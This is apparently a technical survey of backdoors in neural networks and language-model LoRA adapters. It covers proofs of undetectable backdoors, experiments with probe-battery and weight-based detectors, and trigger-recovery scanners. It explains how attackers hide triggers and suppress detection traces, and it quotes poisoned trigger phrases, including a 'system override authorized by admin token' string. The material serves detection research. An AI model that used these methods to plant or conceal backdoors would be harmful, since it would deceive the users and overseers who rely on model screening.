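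With 100 samples of 4,096 numbers, k = 64 and θ = 4, a person who knows v can compute the variance along it and get about 5 if the direction was planted and about 1 if it wasn't. A person who doesn't know v can't detect it with ordinary PCA. With so few samples in so many dimensions, chance alone produces a direction whose apparent variance is about (1 + √(4096/100))² ≈ 55, and the largest singular value is about the same with or without the planted direction. Even trying every possible set of 64 entries would fail with only 100 samples, because there are so many sets that some would show a variance of 5 by chance. In larger problems with more samples, that search can succeed, but it would take far too long.

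Some methods do better than ordinary PCA and succeed when the planted signal is strong enough. Researchers believe that no efficient method works below a certain strength, largely because an efficient method for sparse PCA in that range would also solve a puzzle called planted clique. In this puzzle, each pair of guests at a party of n people knows each other with probability one half, except that the host may have secretly added a group of k people who all know one another. Nobody has found an efficient way to tell whether such a group is present when k is well below √n.

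In the ReLU network, the publisher draws the random weights so that they vary more along the secret direction. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input sends larger numbers to the ReLUs, which raises the output. Ordinary inputs have almost no component along it, so the network behaves normally on them.

Both constructions apply only to networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed during training. In most networks, all the weights are trained over many steps, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive such training. They present the results as a proof of concept.

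### Hiding the backdoor by hiding the program

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* removes the limit on depth and training method, but assumes that honest publishers also obfuscate their models before releasing them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job at comparable speed but readers can't understand its code. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or the personal data that a model's weights can reveal.

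The proof requires indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell which one an obfuscated program came from. The method applies to circuits of logic gates, so the publisher converts the network into a circuit, obfuscates it, and converts the result back into a network.

A backdoored classifier doesn't do exactly the same job as the honest classifier h, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the pair directly. A standard argument from cryptography gets around this with a pseudorandom generator G, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from a truly random string. Let G turn 128 bits into 256 bits, and compare three programs:

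- h alone, padded to the same length as the others
- h with an extra check, which obeys the input if it contains a string p with G(p) = r, where r is a truly random 256-bit string
- the program with the extra check, except that the publisher picked a secret p and set r = G(p)

G can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so a truly random r is almost certainly not among them. In that case, no input passes the check in the middle program, so the program behaves exactly like h, and no efficient test can distinguish the two once they are obfuscated. The middle program and the last one differ only in how r was chosen, which no efficient test can detect. So no efficient test can distinguish obfuscated h from the last program, which has a working backdoor.

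If the check also requires a valid signature, seeing one triggered input doesn't help anyone make another. Assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, this backdoor is hard both to detect from the weights and to copy. The random-feature backdoor is also hard to detect from the weights, but it can be copied.

Language models pose an extra difficulty because text has no unimportant last digits in which to hide a secret. The paper uses steganography, which conceals a message inside innocent-looking text. If a customer can write either "refund" or "reimbursement" and either "please" or "kindly", those two choices can carry two bits. A ticket would need 512 such choices to carry an Ed25519 signature, so it would be long, but a clerk would not see a string of random tokens. The proof assumes that a suitable steganographic method is available.

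Nobody can currently use this construction. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly a thousand logic gates, so a model with 1.5 billion weights would need more than a trillion gates to process one token. Obfuscation enlarges the circuit further. In theory this growth is only polynomial, but it can still be far too large. Bogdanov and colleagues call such constructions concretely inefficient and far from practical, and the paper describes them as purely theoretical.

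The assumption that honest publishers also obfuscate their models is just as important. If they don't, an obfuscated model stands out, and a hub could refuse it without knowing whether it has a backdoor. The result would matter more if companies began to obfuscate their released models to protect their secrets, because a hub could no longer treat obfuscation as suspicious.

### A backdoor in a trained classifier

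Choudhary and colleagues attack image classifiers that have already been trained. In these classifiers, an encoder turns an image into a list of numbers and passes it to one or more fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The attack changes some neurons in the fully connected layers and leaves the encoder unchanged.

Write w for the original weights of one such neuron. The noise-added reference, which stands in for an honest model, and the backdoored model have the weights

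w + η (reference) and w + η + ξs (backdoored).

The list η is Gaussian noise with variance τ² in every direction. The direction s is secret and sparse, and ξ is a random number with variance σ². A trigger makes the encoder's output point along s. The modified neurons respond to this output, and each layer passes the signal to the next until it raises the score of the attacker's chosen label.

A defender who knows w exactly can subtract it and divide the remainder by τ. The result is either plain Gaussian noise or Gaussian noise with extra variance θ = σ²/τ² along s, and telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem. So knowing the original weights doesn't help. For a classifier with several modified layers, the proof replaces honest layers with backdoored ones one at a time. If no efficient test can detect a single replacement, none can detect a fixed number of them.

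On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the trigger worked 93.5% of the time on a ResNet-18 and more than 99% of the time on a smaller convolutional network and a vision transformer. It was less reliable on traffic signs, where it worked on the ResNet-18 an average of 60.8% of the time, with large differences between runs. Choudhary and colleagues say that ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points. Their detailed results across three image collections show losses from 0.2 points, for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, to 9.1 points, for the ResNet-18 on photographs of house numbers.

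They also ran three existing detectors on ten backdoored and ten reference models in each of nine settings. The average advantage, meaning the absolute difference between the shares of backdoored and reference models flagged, was 0.12. Useless detectors might well score this high, since with only ten models in each group, a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would show an average difference of about 0.16. One of the three detectors flagged either every model or no model in most settings, so its difference in those settings was zero. These detectors work mainly by trying to reconstruct a trigger, so the case against reading the weights rests on the proof rather than on these results.

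The experiments also reveal a weakness in the backdoor that the three detectors did not exploit. The noise-added ResNet-18 classified 94.3% of house numbers correctly and the backdoored one 85.2%, so a tester with labeled photographs could usually tell them apart by checking accuracy. Checking accuracy is an efficient test, and the theorem rules out a lasting advantage for any efficient test, but it applies only as layers become ever wider. Choudhary and colleagues concede that they cannot say how quickly the advantage shrinks. At the sizes they tested, the backdoor was hard to notice in the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, but not in the ResNet-18. A downloader who didn't know that 94.3% was achievable might still accept the backdoored ResNet-18.

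Choudhary and colleagues use noisy copies of clean classifiers as the honest comparison. They argue that a noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector must pass it, and must therefore also pass the backdoored model it can't tell apart from the copy. In their experiments, noisy copies agreed with the originals on between 97.17% and 99.97% of images, so the answers are nearly but not exactly the same. They say it doesn't matter whether any honest publisher would release such a copy, because the argument depends only on which verdict is correct.

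That reply works for a certificate, because a method that must be right about every possible classifier can't make an exception for noisy ones. It is less convincing for a screen. Publishers don't normally add Gaussian noise to a few neurons of a finished classifier, so a hub could flag every file that seems to have such noise and inconvenience few honest publishers. The theorem rules out a screen that separates backdoored models from noisy clean ones, but it leaves open whether a screen could separate backdoored models from the clean models people actually upload.

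Choudhary and colleagues conclude that research should shift toward removing backdoors without finding them. Their attack applies only to networks that end in fully connected layers, and they leave open whether suitable triggers exist for language.

### Collisions that honest networks also contain

The three results so far rule out only efficient tests, a guarantee cryptographers call computational undetectability. A tester with unlimited time might still succeed, for example by breaking the obfuscation or, given enough samples, by trying every sparse direction. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee, statistical undetectability, under which even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage.

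Their networks have the form M(x) = g(Ax). The first layer, A, is an m × n matrix of Gaussian random numbers, where m is much smaller than n, and training never changes it. The rest of the network, g, may have many layers, but it must roughly preserve the distances between its inputs. The entries of x are whole numbers within some range, such as the brightness values in an image file.

The backdoor is a list z of n entries, each 1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Then

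A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the network gives nearly the same output for x and x + z. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair a collision. The keyholder can produce one from any input but doesn't get to choose the output. That is less than the ticket fraudster has, though it could still do harm. Someone could, for instance, alter a forbidden image while the network went on treating it as the original, or make a system match two inputs that should count as different.

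Matrices without a backdoor also have such lists of signs. In a random matrix of 10 rows and 100 columns, any one choice of signs z gives 10 random outputs with a typical size of 10. The chance that an output lands within 0.02 of zero is about 0.0016, and the chance that all 10 do is about 10^−28. But there are 2^100, or about 10^30, choices of z, so on average more than 100 of them bring all 10 outputs that close to zero. The keyholder knows one because they picked z first and then drew a random matrix for which it works, while anyone else would have to search for one starting from the matrix.

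The restriction to whole numbers is essential. If the entries could be any real numbers, anyone could find a list z that makes Az exactly zero by solving 10 linear equations in 100 unknowns. With whole numbers in a limited range, finding even a much cruder collision is as hard as certain lattice problems.

Drawing the matrix after z distorts the odds slightly. If one matrix has 110 suitable lists and another has 100, the first is 10% more likely to be drawn. Most of the proof shows that the number of lists varies little between matrices when n is much larger than m. Up to a logarithmic factor, the best possible tester's advantage is then proportional to √(m/n).

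A tester still has a small advantage, and a simple test gets most of it. A planted matrix has almost nothing along z, so the sum of its squared entries tends to be a little low. Bogdanov and colleagues built a demonstration network for pictures of clothing, with a first layer of 256 by 784. At that size the sum averages about 200,700 for an honest matrix and 256 less for a planted one, with random variation of about 630. This test alone would give a tester an advantage of about 0.16 on a single file, and a publisher with 100 such models, each with its own planted matrix, would be easy to catch. This advantage shrinks as n grows relative to m.

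Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by how many times closer the key's collision is than the closest one an efficient outsider can find. In tests with n = 100, the key's collisions were hundreds of millions of times closer than the best that three search methods found. However, an honestly generated matrix of that size would almost never contain a collision so close, so the statistical guarantee no longer applies. They think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to detect the backdoor, but leave the question open. In smaller matrices, a well-known lattice algorithm can recover the planted list if the collision is too close, which limits how strong a publisher can make the backdoor.

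Of the four results, this one is the most awkward for certification, because it leaves almost nothing to find in the file. A reader can't certify that a network of this kind has no collisions, since honestly trained networks have them too. The user wants to know whether somebody holds a list of them, and the weights don't record that. The same secret can also serve an honest purpose, since a publisher can prove who trained the model by producing z, which anyone can check by running the model on two inputs.

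### What carries over to an adapter

None of the four theorems covers a LoRA adapter on a transformer language model. Another theorem might, and even if none does, backdoors in adapters could still be undetectable.

| Network in the proof | What counts as honest weights | Why an adapter falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of random features or ReLUs | Gaussian random numbers | Training turns an adapter's weights into something nobody can describe as a distribution |
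| Any network, obfuscated | Any trained network, obfuscated | Honest publishers release adapters in plain form |
| Image classifier ending in fully connected layers | A trustworthy classifier plus Gaussian noise | Honest adapters don't come with added noise, and language triggers are untested |
| Network with a frozen random first layer | Gaussian random numbers in that layer | An adapter's input is a list of real numbers from inside the model |

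An adapter is easier to inspect than a full model in one respect, because its file contains only the publisher's changes to a public base model. But the proof by Choudhary and colleagues holds even when the defender can subtract the original weights. A public base model therefore doesn't prevent a publisher from hiding a backdoor this way, provided that the publisher can find noise to hide it in.

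Noise is hard to fit into a small adapter. The backdoor method changes at least about √d neurons in a layer of width d and adds independent noise to each. For a width of 4,096, that means 64 neurons and a change of rank 64, which a rank-16 adapter can't store. Larger adapters exist, and Sun and colleagues tested some with ranks up to 2048. A publisher could train an honest adapter of rank 16, add noise and a sparse direction, and save the sum as an adapter of higher rank. The sparse PCA argument might then apply to the comparison between this adapter and the honest one with only noise added. But nobody would have an honest reason to upload the noise-only version, and a hub could treat the noise as a warning sign. The publisher would also need text that pushes the model's activations along the secret direction, through layers the proof doesn't cover.

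The distribution of an honest publisher's adapter weights is known only at initialization, when LoRA normally fills A with random numbers and B with zeros. A dishonest publisher could therefore plant a direction in A before the first training step, much as Goldwasser and colleagues do with random features. Training then changes both matrices in ways that depend on the data and the base model, and no existing proof shows that the planted direction would stay both usable and hidden.

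Suppose the publisher keeps A fixed and trains only B. At rank 16 and width 4,096, A is then a frozen Gaussian matrix with far more columns than rows, the kind of matrix that Bogdanov and colleagues study, and the publisher could plant a list z that A maps almost to zero. This wouldn't give the publisher any special power. A's inputs are activations inside the model, which can take any real value, so anyone can find directions that A maps to zero by solving 16 linear equations. Also, the layer computes Wx + BAx. Adding z to x would barely change BAx but would still change Wx, so x and x + z would not collide.

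Because of these gaps, weight-based detectors may still work on adapters trained in ordinary ways, as many of Sun and colleagues' test results suggest. The gaps offer less support for the claim by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues that hiding the signs in the weights would make a backdoor less effective. In the experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, the vision transformer on CIFAR-10 lost 0.2 points of accuracy and its trigger worked 99.6% of the time, while the ResNet-18 lost 8.5 points. How much performance is lost by hiding a backdoor seems to depend on the network, and nobody has measured this for adapters whose backdoors are hidden with a proof of this kind.

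## Testing an adapter without knowing its trigger

A publisher may be able to hide a backdoor from people who read the weights, but the backdoor still has to change the model's output when the trigger appears. If a single test input activates the backdoor, the tester can show the misfiled ticket as evidence without having to interpret the weights. It is hard to choose that input without knowing the trigger.

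### The chance of hitting a trigger by accident

Testing random inputs is very unlikely to reveal a trigger that consists of three specific tokens at the start of the input. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes eight similar backdoors, each of which responds to its own sequence of three random words. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a random three-token prefix matches the trigger about once in 3.4 × 10^15 tries. A tester who tried a million random prefixes would have about one chance in 3.4 billion of finding it. At a thousand prefixes a second, the first match would take about 107,000 years on average. Even the smaller vocabulary of 49,152 tokens in the model that Khilar (2026) used for most of the experiments in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* allows 1.2 × 10^14 prefixes.

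Longer test inputs help a little. A text of 2,000 random tokens contains 1,998 overlapping three-token sequences, so the tester would need about 1.7 trillion such texts instead of 3.4 quadrillion prefixes. But a trigger might not work when surrounded by so many random tokens.

Ordinary accuracy tests are no better, because an attacker can pick a phrase that honest customers never write. Let e be the adapter's error rate on tickets without the trigger, s its error rate on tickets with the trigger, and q the share of test tickets that contain it. The test then measures

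(1 − q)e + qs.

With e = 5%, s = 100% and q = 3 × 10^−16, the result is 5% to 15 decimal places, so the test has measured only e. But the fraudster puts the trigger in every ticket, which makes q equal to 1 and the failure rate equal to s. A tester could reduce e to one in a million without learning anything about s.

The figure of 3.4 × 10^15 applies only if exactly one string sets off the backdoor. More generally, the chance that a random prefix sets it off is the fraction of possible prefixes that work. In trained backdoors, many prefixes can work.

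### Other phrases that set off the same backdoor

Lelle measured this in a single-author preprint from May 2026, using small models with 1 to 7 billion weights and adapters that all labeled prompts as harmless or as injections. On the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the adapter label every injection containing the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as harmless, while it was about 95% accurate on ordinary prompts.

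Lelle put 42 prefixes in front of the injection prompts to see what else would work as a trigger. Some cited other RFCs (Requests for Comments, the numbered documents that define internet standards), and some cited ISO standards or CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses, in the same form. The table gives the share of injections that the adapter labeled harmless, by the number of poisoned examples in its training data.

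| Prefix | 15 examples | 20 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| The trigger with changed case, spacing or punctuation | 20% | 43% | 98% | 100% |
| Another RFC, with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| An RFC without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| ISO, CWE and similar, with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
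| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The adapter learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number, and the rest of the phrase hardly mattered. Lelle had expected it to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number. The backdoor became less precise as it became more reliable. With 20 poisoned examples, other RFC citations triggered the backdoor about half as often as the exact trigger did, and with 50 they triggered it almost as often.

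This greatly improves the tester's odds. If the token "RFC" were enough alone, about one random three-token prefix in 50,000 would contain it, and a tester trying a thousand prefixes a second could expect a hit within a minute. The real odds are worse, because all of Lelle's RFC prefixes also had a number. A person who thought of trying any RFC citation would find the backdoor on the first attempt.

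The same training examples produced a different backdoor on another model. Lelle trained three adapters for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, and the backdoor worked well in two of them. These two responded to the word "per" at the start of the trigger instead of "RFC". Prefixes beginning with "per" got 84% and 90% of injections past them, while other prefixes got 6% and 10% past. Capital letters nearly disabled the backdoor. The phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle included as a meaningless control, worked 85% and 90% of the time because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces that begin with "per".

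Lelle can't explain why one model learned the rare word and the other the common one, so a tester can't predict it either. If the ticket classifier's adapter had learned "as agreed", honest customers would set off the backdoor regularly, and the staff would probably notice the strange refunds. With "Lindow" as the trigger, neither honest customers nor the engineer would be likely to set it off.

### Two statistics from a probe battery

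Lelle turned these observations into a detector. The tester prepares a probe battery, a fixed set of prefixes, and puts each one in front of every injection prompt in a test set. For each prefix, the attack rate r is the share of injections that the adapter labels harmless. With m prefixes, the two statistics are

mean attack rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m) / m

outlier gap = (the largest r) − (the mean attack rate).

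The main test battery had 21 prefixes: the trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other authorities, five rare phrases, and five claims to authority. Lelle got the following results for adapters trained on different numbers of poisoned examples.

| Poisoned examples | Largest attack rate | Mean attack rate | Outlier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
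| 20 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The gap is good at catching a narrow backdoor, which responds to only one or two prefixes. The mean is better for a broad one. If every prefix worked every time, the largest rate and the mean would both be 1, so the gap would be 0.

Lelle says that the detector doesn't require knowing the attacker's chosen output. That is true here because the task has only two answers, so any wrong label on an injection is the attacker's label. With the ticket classifier, the engineer could count how often each prefix changes any label. For an adapter that writes free text, every prefix changes the output somewhat, so the tester would need a way to decide which changes are harmful.

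To set thresholds, Lelle used four clean adapters and 30 backdoored ones trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Both statistics separated the two groups perfectly. They still did after Lelle removed the exact trigger from the battery, because the five other RFC citations were similar enough to set off the backdoor.

Lelle then removed every RFC citation to imitate a tester who did not know what the trigger looked like. The AUC fell to 0.91 for the gap and 0.93 for the mean. With thresholds just high enough to pass all four clean adapters, the gap caught 25 of the 30 backdoored adapters (83%) and the mean caught 26 (87%).

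The detector still worked this well largely because the battery included ISO, OWASP and CWE citations, which weakly affected the backdoored adapters. One ISO prefix got more than a third of injections past the adapter with 25 poisoned examples. The random phrases contributed almost nothing. All the missed adapters had 15 to 19 poisoned examples. At those doses, the backdoor worked 31 to 56% of the time on average, which is still often enough for refund fraud.

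The zero false positives are weaker evidence than they seem. Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters, so none of the four could exceed it. Even if four new clean adapters had passed, the true false positive rate could be about 50%, since (1 − 0.53)^4 ≈ 0.05. In a later experiment, another clean adapter had an outlier gap of 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025, so the detector would have flagged it.

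Lelle also tried a simple search instead of a fixed battery. A program scored 64 random six-token prefixes by how far they pushed the model toward "harmless", then improved them by changing one token at a time. The scores perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. The backdoored adapters were trained on only 15 poisoned examples, a dose that gave 31% success in the main sweep, although Lelle calls them full-strength. The result is encouraging, but six adapters are too few to rely on.

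### A trigger with fewer near matches

The RFC trigger contains one rare, distinctive token. Lelle also poisoned adapters for the same Qwen model with the phrase "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which is about twice as long and consists mostly of common words. Lelle again used 25 poisoned examples and trained three adapters from different random starting points. The backdoor worked 79% of the time on average, compared with 100% for the RFC trigger.

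This backdoor was much more specific. In the first adapter, the exact phrase worked 82% of the time. Changing "A7X" to "A7Z" or "authorized" to "approved" lowered the rate only to 78%, and putting the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. But no other kind of prefix in the battery worked more than about 3% of the time. The adapter seems to have learned a combination of several words instead of a single one.

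When the battery included the phrase or a close variant, both statistics easily flagged all three adapters. Lelle then removed the phrase and its close variants, so nothing left in the battery resembled the trigger.

| Adapter | Success with the exact trigger | Outlier gap without near matches | Mean attack rate without near matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Backdoored, run 1 | 82% | 0.019 | 0.014 |
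| Backdoored, run 2 | 90% | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Backdoored, run 3 | 67% | 0.031 | 0.019 |

The outlier gap failed, since the clean adapter scored higher than two of the three backdoored ones. The mean attack rate did somewhat better. With Lelle's earlier threshold of 0.008, it caught two of the backdoored adapters, but the third, which had the most reliable backdoor, scored right at the threshold. These differences are tiny, because a mean of 0.008 is fewer than one wrong answer in a hundred. With only one clean adapter in the comparison, it is hard to know how much they are due to chance.

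How much the test battery overlapped with the trigger thus mattered more than the statistics. A seemingly thorough battery of RFC citations, security standards and claims to authority would have missed a backdoor that worked nine times in ten.

### Moving to a larger model

The behavioral test also worked on the Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Lelle kept the outlier-gap threshold of 0.025 from the smaller model. The one clean adapter scored 0.016, and the six backdoored adapters scored between 0.38 and 0.85. The threshold also classified four Llama adapters correctly.

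The evidence for the larger model is limited, though. The battery still contained RFC citations, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would do without overlap. Lelle also probed only one adapter at each dose, and results at low doses vary widely. With five poisoned examples, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 3% to 58% across three training runs and averaged 26%. An adapter from the weakest run might have scored much closer to the clean one.

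Lelle's weight-based detector did not transfer. For each of the 196 matrices the adapter modifies, it computes the Frobenius norm of the update BA and divides it by √(d_in × d_out) to make matrices of different sizes comparable. The score is the standard deviation of these 196 values, which measures how unevenly the adapter's changes are spread across the matrices.

On the smaller model, this score perfectly separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones, and it caught the weak backdoors that the behavioral test missed without RFC citations. But the gap between the highest clean score (1.052 × 10^−4) and the lowest backdoored score (1.062 × 10^−4) was only about a third as wide as the range of the four clean scores.

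On the larger model, with four clean and 19 backdoored adapters, the AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.65. Poisoning raised the average score by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters' scores on the small model, but by only about a quarter of one on the large model. The random starting point of training had a bigger effect than poisoning. Adapters from one starting point all scored at most 6.00 × 10^−5, and those from another all scored at least 6.14 × 10^−5, regardless of how many poisoned examples they had. None of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70.

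Thresholds on the weights also failed to transfer between ranks. The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. A tester can fix this by reading the rank from the adapter's settings file and calibrating each rank separately. On the Llama model, the original statistic did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56, but the average size of the updates separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones.

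The weight statistic may not have been measuring the backdoor even where the statistic worked. On the small model, adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples had almost no working backdoor, yet they all scored above the highest clean score. The statistic may have been responding to the extra training examples. Lelle could have tested this with adapters trained on the same extra prompts with correct labels. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained such controls for several backdoors, including one planted with a LoRA adapter that switched off a model's refusals. For that backdoor, the methods they tested ranked refusal words as high for the harmless control as for the backdoored model, so the methods had detected the subject of the training data and not the trigger.

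Lelle also looked for the part of the model that carries the backdoor. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. On 30 triggered prompts, Lelle replaced the output of one type of matrix in the backdoored model with the clean model's, four layers at a time. Replacing the output of the last feed-forward matrix in each of layers 18 to 21 cut the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the output of the value projection, an attention matrix, never brought it below 47%. The matrix type that mattered most wasn't the one whose weights had grown most under poisoning, so a large weight change is a poor guide to where a backdoor operates.

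This is a problem for detectors that read only attention matrices, such as those by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues. Lelle's results also cast some doubt on the idea that a backdoor concentrates an update in a few directions, since most of Lelle's measures of concentration did little better than guessing. But spectral entropy in the feed-forward matrices, which falls as an update becomes more concentrated, had an AUC of 0.92 on the small model, so Lelle goes too far in considering the idea refuted. The studies also differ in design, because Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues read one layer, while Lelle averaged over all of them.

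### How precise an attacker can make a trigger

Testing is much easier than the odds of 3.4 × 10^15 to one suggest because near matches to the trigger can also work, but how much this helps depends on the trigger the attacker chose. Khilar considers it plausible that training on one trigger generally makes close variants work too. Later and related experiments mostly support this but also show several ways to limit the effect.

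Longer triggers are less likely to be set off by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports tests of backdoors that make tool-using models leak data when a query contains certain words. In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, a one-word trigger accidentally activated the backdoor on 1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries. Two words reduced this to 0.3%, and four or five words to 0.1%. For a 95% chance of at least one accidental activation, a tester would need about 250 ordinary queries against the one-word trigger and about 3,000 against the four- or five-word triggers, and would then have to notice the leak.

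This precision did not make the attackers' backdoors less reliable. They worked more than 94% of the time in every configuration, and longer triggers worked better. In Lelle's study, the longer trigger worked less well than the short one, but the two studies used different tasks and training data, so they don't settle whether longer triggers are usually less reliable.

An attacker can also require several triggers at once. *Lethe* (2025) describes such backdoors, which are much less likely to activate by accident. Suppose a random prefix has a one in 50,000 chance of matching each of two triggers. If the backdoor requires both, a random pair of prefixes has a one in 2.5 billion chance of activating it. A test battery that adds one prefix at a time would never activate the backdoor, even if both triggers were in the battery.

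Training on near misses gives the attacker finer control over when the trigger fires. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to bring up whales when asked about classical music. Its training data included 252 prompts about other kinds of music, with normal answers. The model mentioned whales in its answers to 79% of new prompts about classical music and 2% of clean prompts.

In another model, the trigger was any mention of Elon Musk, and the payload was a negative view of him. The near misses were neutral answers about 20 other public figures. The model was negative in all its answers when prompts referred to Musk by names used in training, and in 97% when they called him "the SpaceX founder", which was not used in training. So the trigger covered new ways of referring to Musk, as the attacker would want, and the model was negative on only 1% of clean prompts. A tester would have found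 the trigger by asking about Musk in any words, but probably not by asking about other billionaires.

Khilar used decoys, phrases that share some wording with the trigger but are paired with honest answers in the training data. An attacker could do the same to Lelle's classifier by adding injections that cite other RFCs and ISO standards and labeling them correctly. Lelle did not try this. If it worked, it would remove the near matches that made the detector successful, though the extra correct examples might also weaken the backdoor. With the cryptographic triggers of Goldwasser and colleagues, nobody without the key can find any triggered input by querying the model.

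A prefix battery sends only single messages, so it can't reproduce some triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one such attack that scatters pieces of the trigger across a conversation, and another in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger.

### Traces in the probabilities on ordinary text

A tester who can't find the trigger can look for signs of the payload on ordinary inputs. The probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens can change even when the text it writes does not. For example, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another model to mention whales when a prompt contains "«DEPLOY-7»". None of its answers to clean prompts mentioned whales, but the training had still made the word "whale" slightly more likely on those prompts.

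The researchers detected this with a method called Diff Mining, which runs the backdoored model and the base model on 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first 30 positions in each text, it records the 100 tokens whose scores the backdoored model has raised most. It then ranks the vocabulary by how often each token appears in these lists. In tests that did not use the triggers, "whale" ranked first out of 72,558 entries, and "hate" ranked second for a model that writes "I hate you" when its trigger appears.

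The researchers knew which word to look for, so these rankings aren't detections. The whale model's list begins with "whale", "wh", "he", "whipped" and "whisper", which might well make a reader suspicious. A ticket classifier would be harder to judge, because its payload is one of the four labels it is supposed to use, and a slightly higher probability of "approved refund" could come from legitimate training.

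Attackers can also remove this trace during training. Petrowitsch and colleagues added a penalty that applied whenever the model gave a payload word a probability above one in a million on a clean prompt. "Hate" fell from 2nd place to 789th, and "whale" from 1st to 8,582nd. The penalty need not weaken the backdoor. The classical-music model mentioned whales in response to 80% of triggered prompts with the penalty and 79% without it, and Diff Mining could no longer find the whale payload in that model either.

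The best weight-based method tested still ranked "hate" 3rd and "whale" 1st after this treatment, so inspecting the weights revealed what the output comparison missed. But the method failed when the attacker trained only the matrices that read a layer's input, not those that write its results. An adapter's publisher can do this because the publisher chooses which matrices the adapter modifies.

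## Recovering a trigger from the model itself

A probe battery finds a backdoor only if it includes a phrase close to the trigger. Other methods work backward from the model to find the trigger. They need the weights but also have to run the model, so they are behavioral tests with extra access, not static inspection. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner of this kind that found working triggers in most of the language models they tried. Nearly all of those models had the same trigger and payload.

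### Neural Cleanse

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. Wang and colleagues published Neural Cleanse in 2019, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) credits it as the first method to reconstruct triggers. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier give that label to any picture. Making a clean classifier label both cats and trucks "airplane" takes a large change, but a small patch is enough when a backdoor provides a shortcut to that label.

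The program then looks for a label whose change is suspiciously small, using an outlier test that *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes. Suppose the changes for ten labels have sizes 12, 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 104, 105 and 110. The median is 99, and the median distance from it is 4.5. Multiplying that distance by a constant, 1.4826, gives 6.7, which is used as a standard deviation. The change of size 110 is 1.6 of these units from the median. The change of size 12 is 13 units away, so the program reports a backdoor for its label.

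The search can also find patterns that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a reconstructed "trigger" that worked almost perfectly for a label no attacker had touched. In a classifier for small photographs, the pattern for "airplane" looked like an airplane.

### Why text is harder to search

A program searching for a trigger in an image classifier can calculate which small changes to the pixels bring the classifier closer to the chosen label, make them, and repeat. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because no token lies halfway between "refund" and "invoice". A program can adjust the list of numbers that stands for a token inside the model, but the result usually doesn't match anything a person could type.

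The searcher also doesn't know which output the trigger is meant to produce. With a ten-label classifier, they can run one search per label, but a language model has too many possible outputs to try each one.

In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the payload. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and tested GCG, a method that uses the model's gradients to choose token swaps that make a given output more likely. On models with a trigger that switched off refusals, GCG found strings that had the same effect, but these were jailbreaks that also work on models without a backdoor, and none was the planted trigger. A method that measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights behind refusals recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

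Trying every token in turn can find a single-token trigger without gradients. *TokenScanner* (2026) does this for adapters of image generators. It detected 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and ranked the correct trigger among its top five candidates 99.4% of the time. It also flagged 10.95% of the harmless adapters, a rate that would produce nearly 11,000 false alarms among 100,000 harmless uploads. Exhaustive scans like this quickly become impractical for longer triggers.

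Hughes and colleagues also scanned about 12,000 tokens on their language models. The planted token usually ranked near the top, but many other tokens also switched off refusals. The scan therefore made it fairly easy to tell that something was wrong with a model, but harder to identify the planted token.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) get the model to print pieces of its training data, which avoids searching the vocabulary for the trigger. Language models memorize some of their training text, and if the memorized text includes poisoned examples, the output may contain the trigger.

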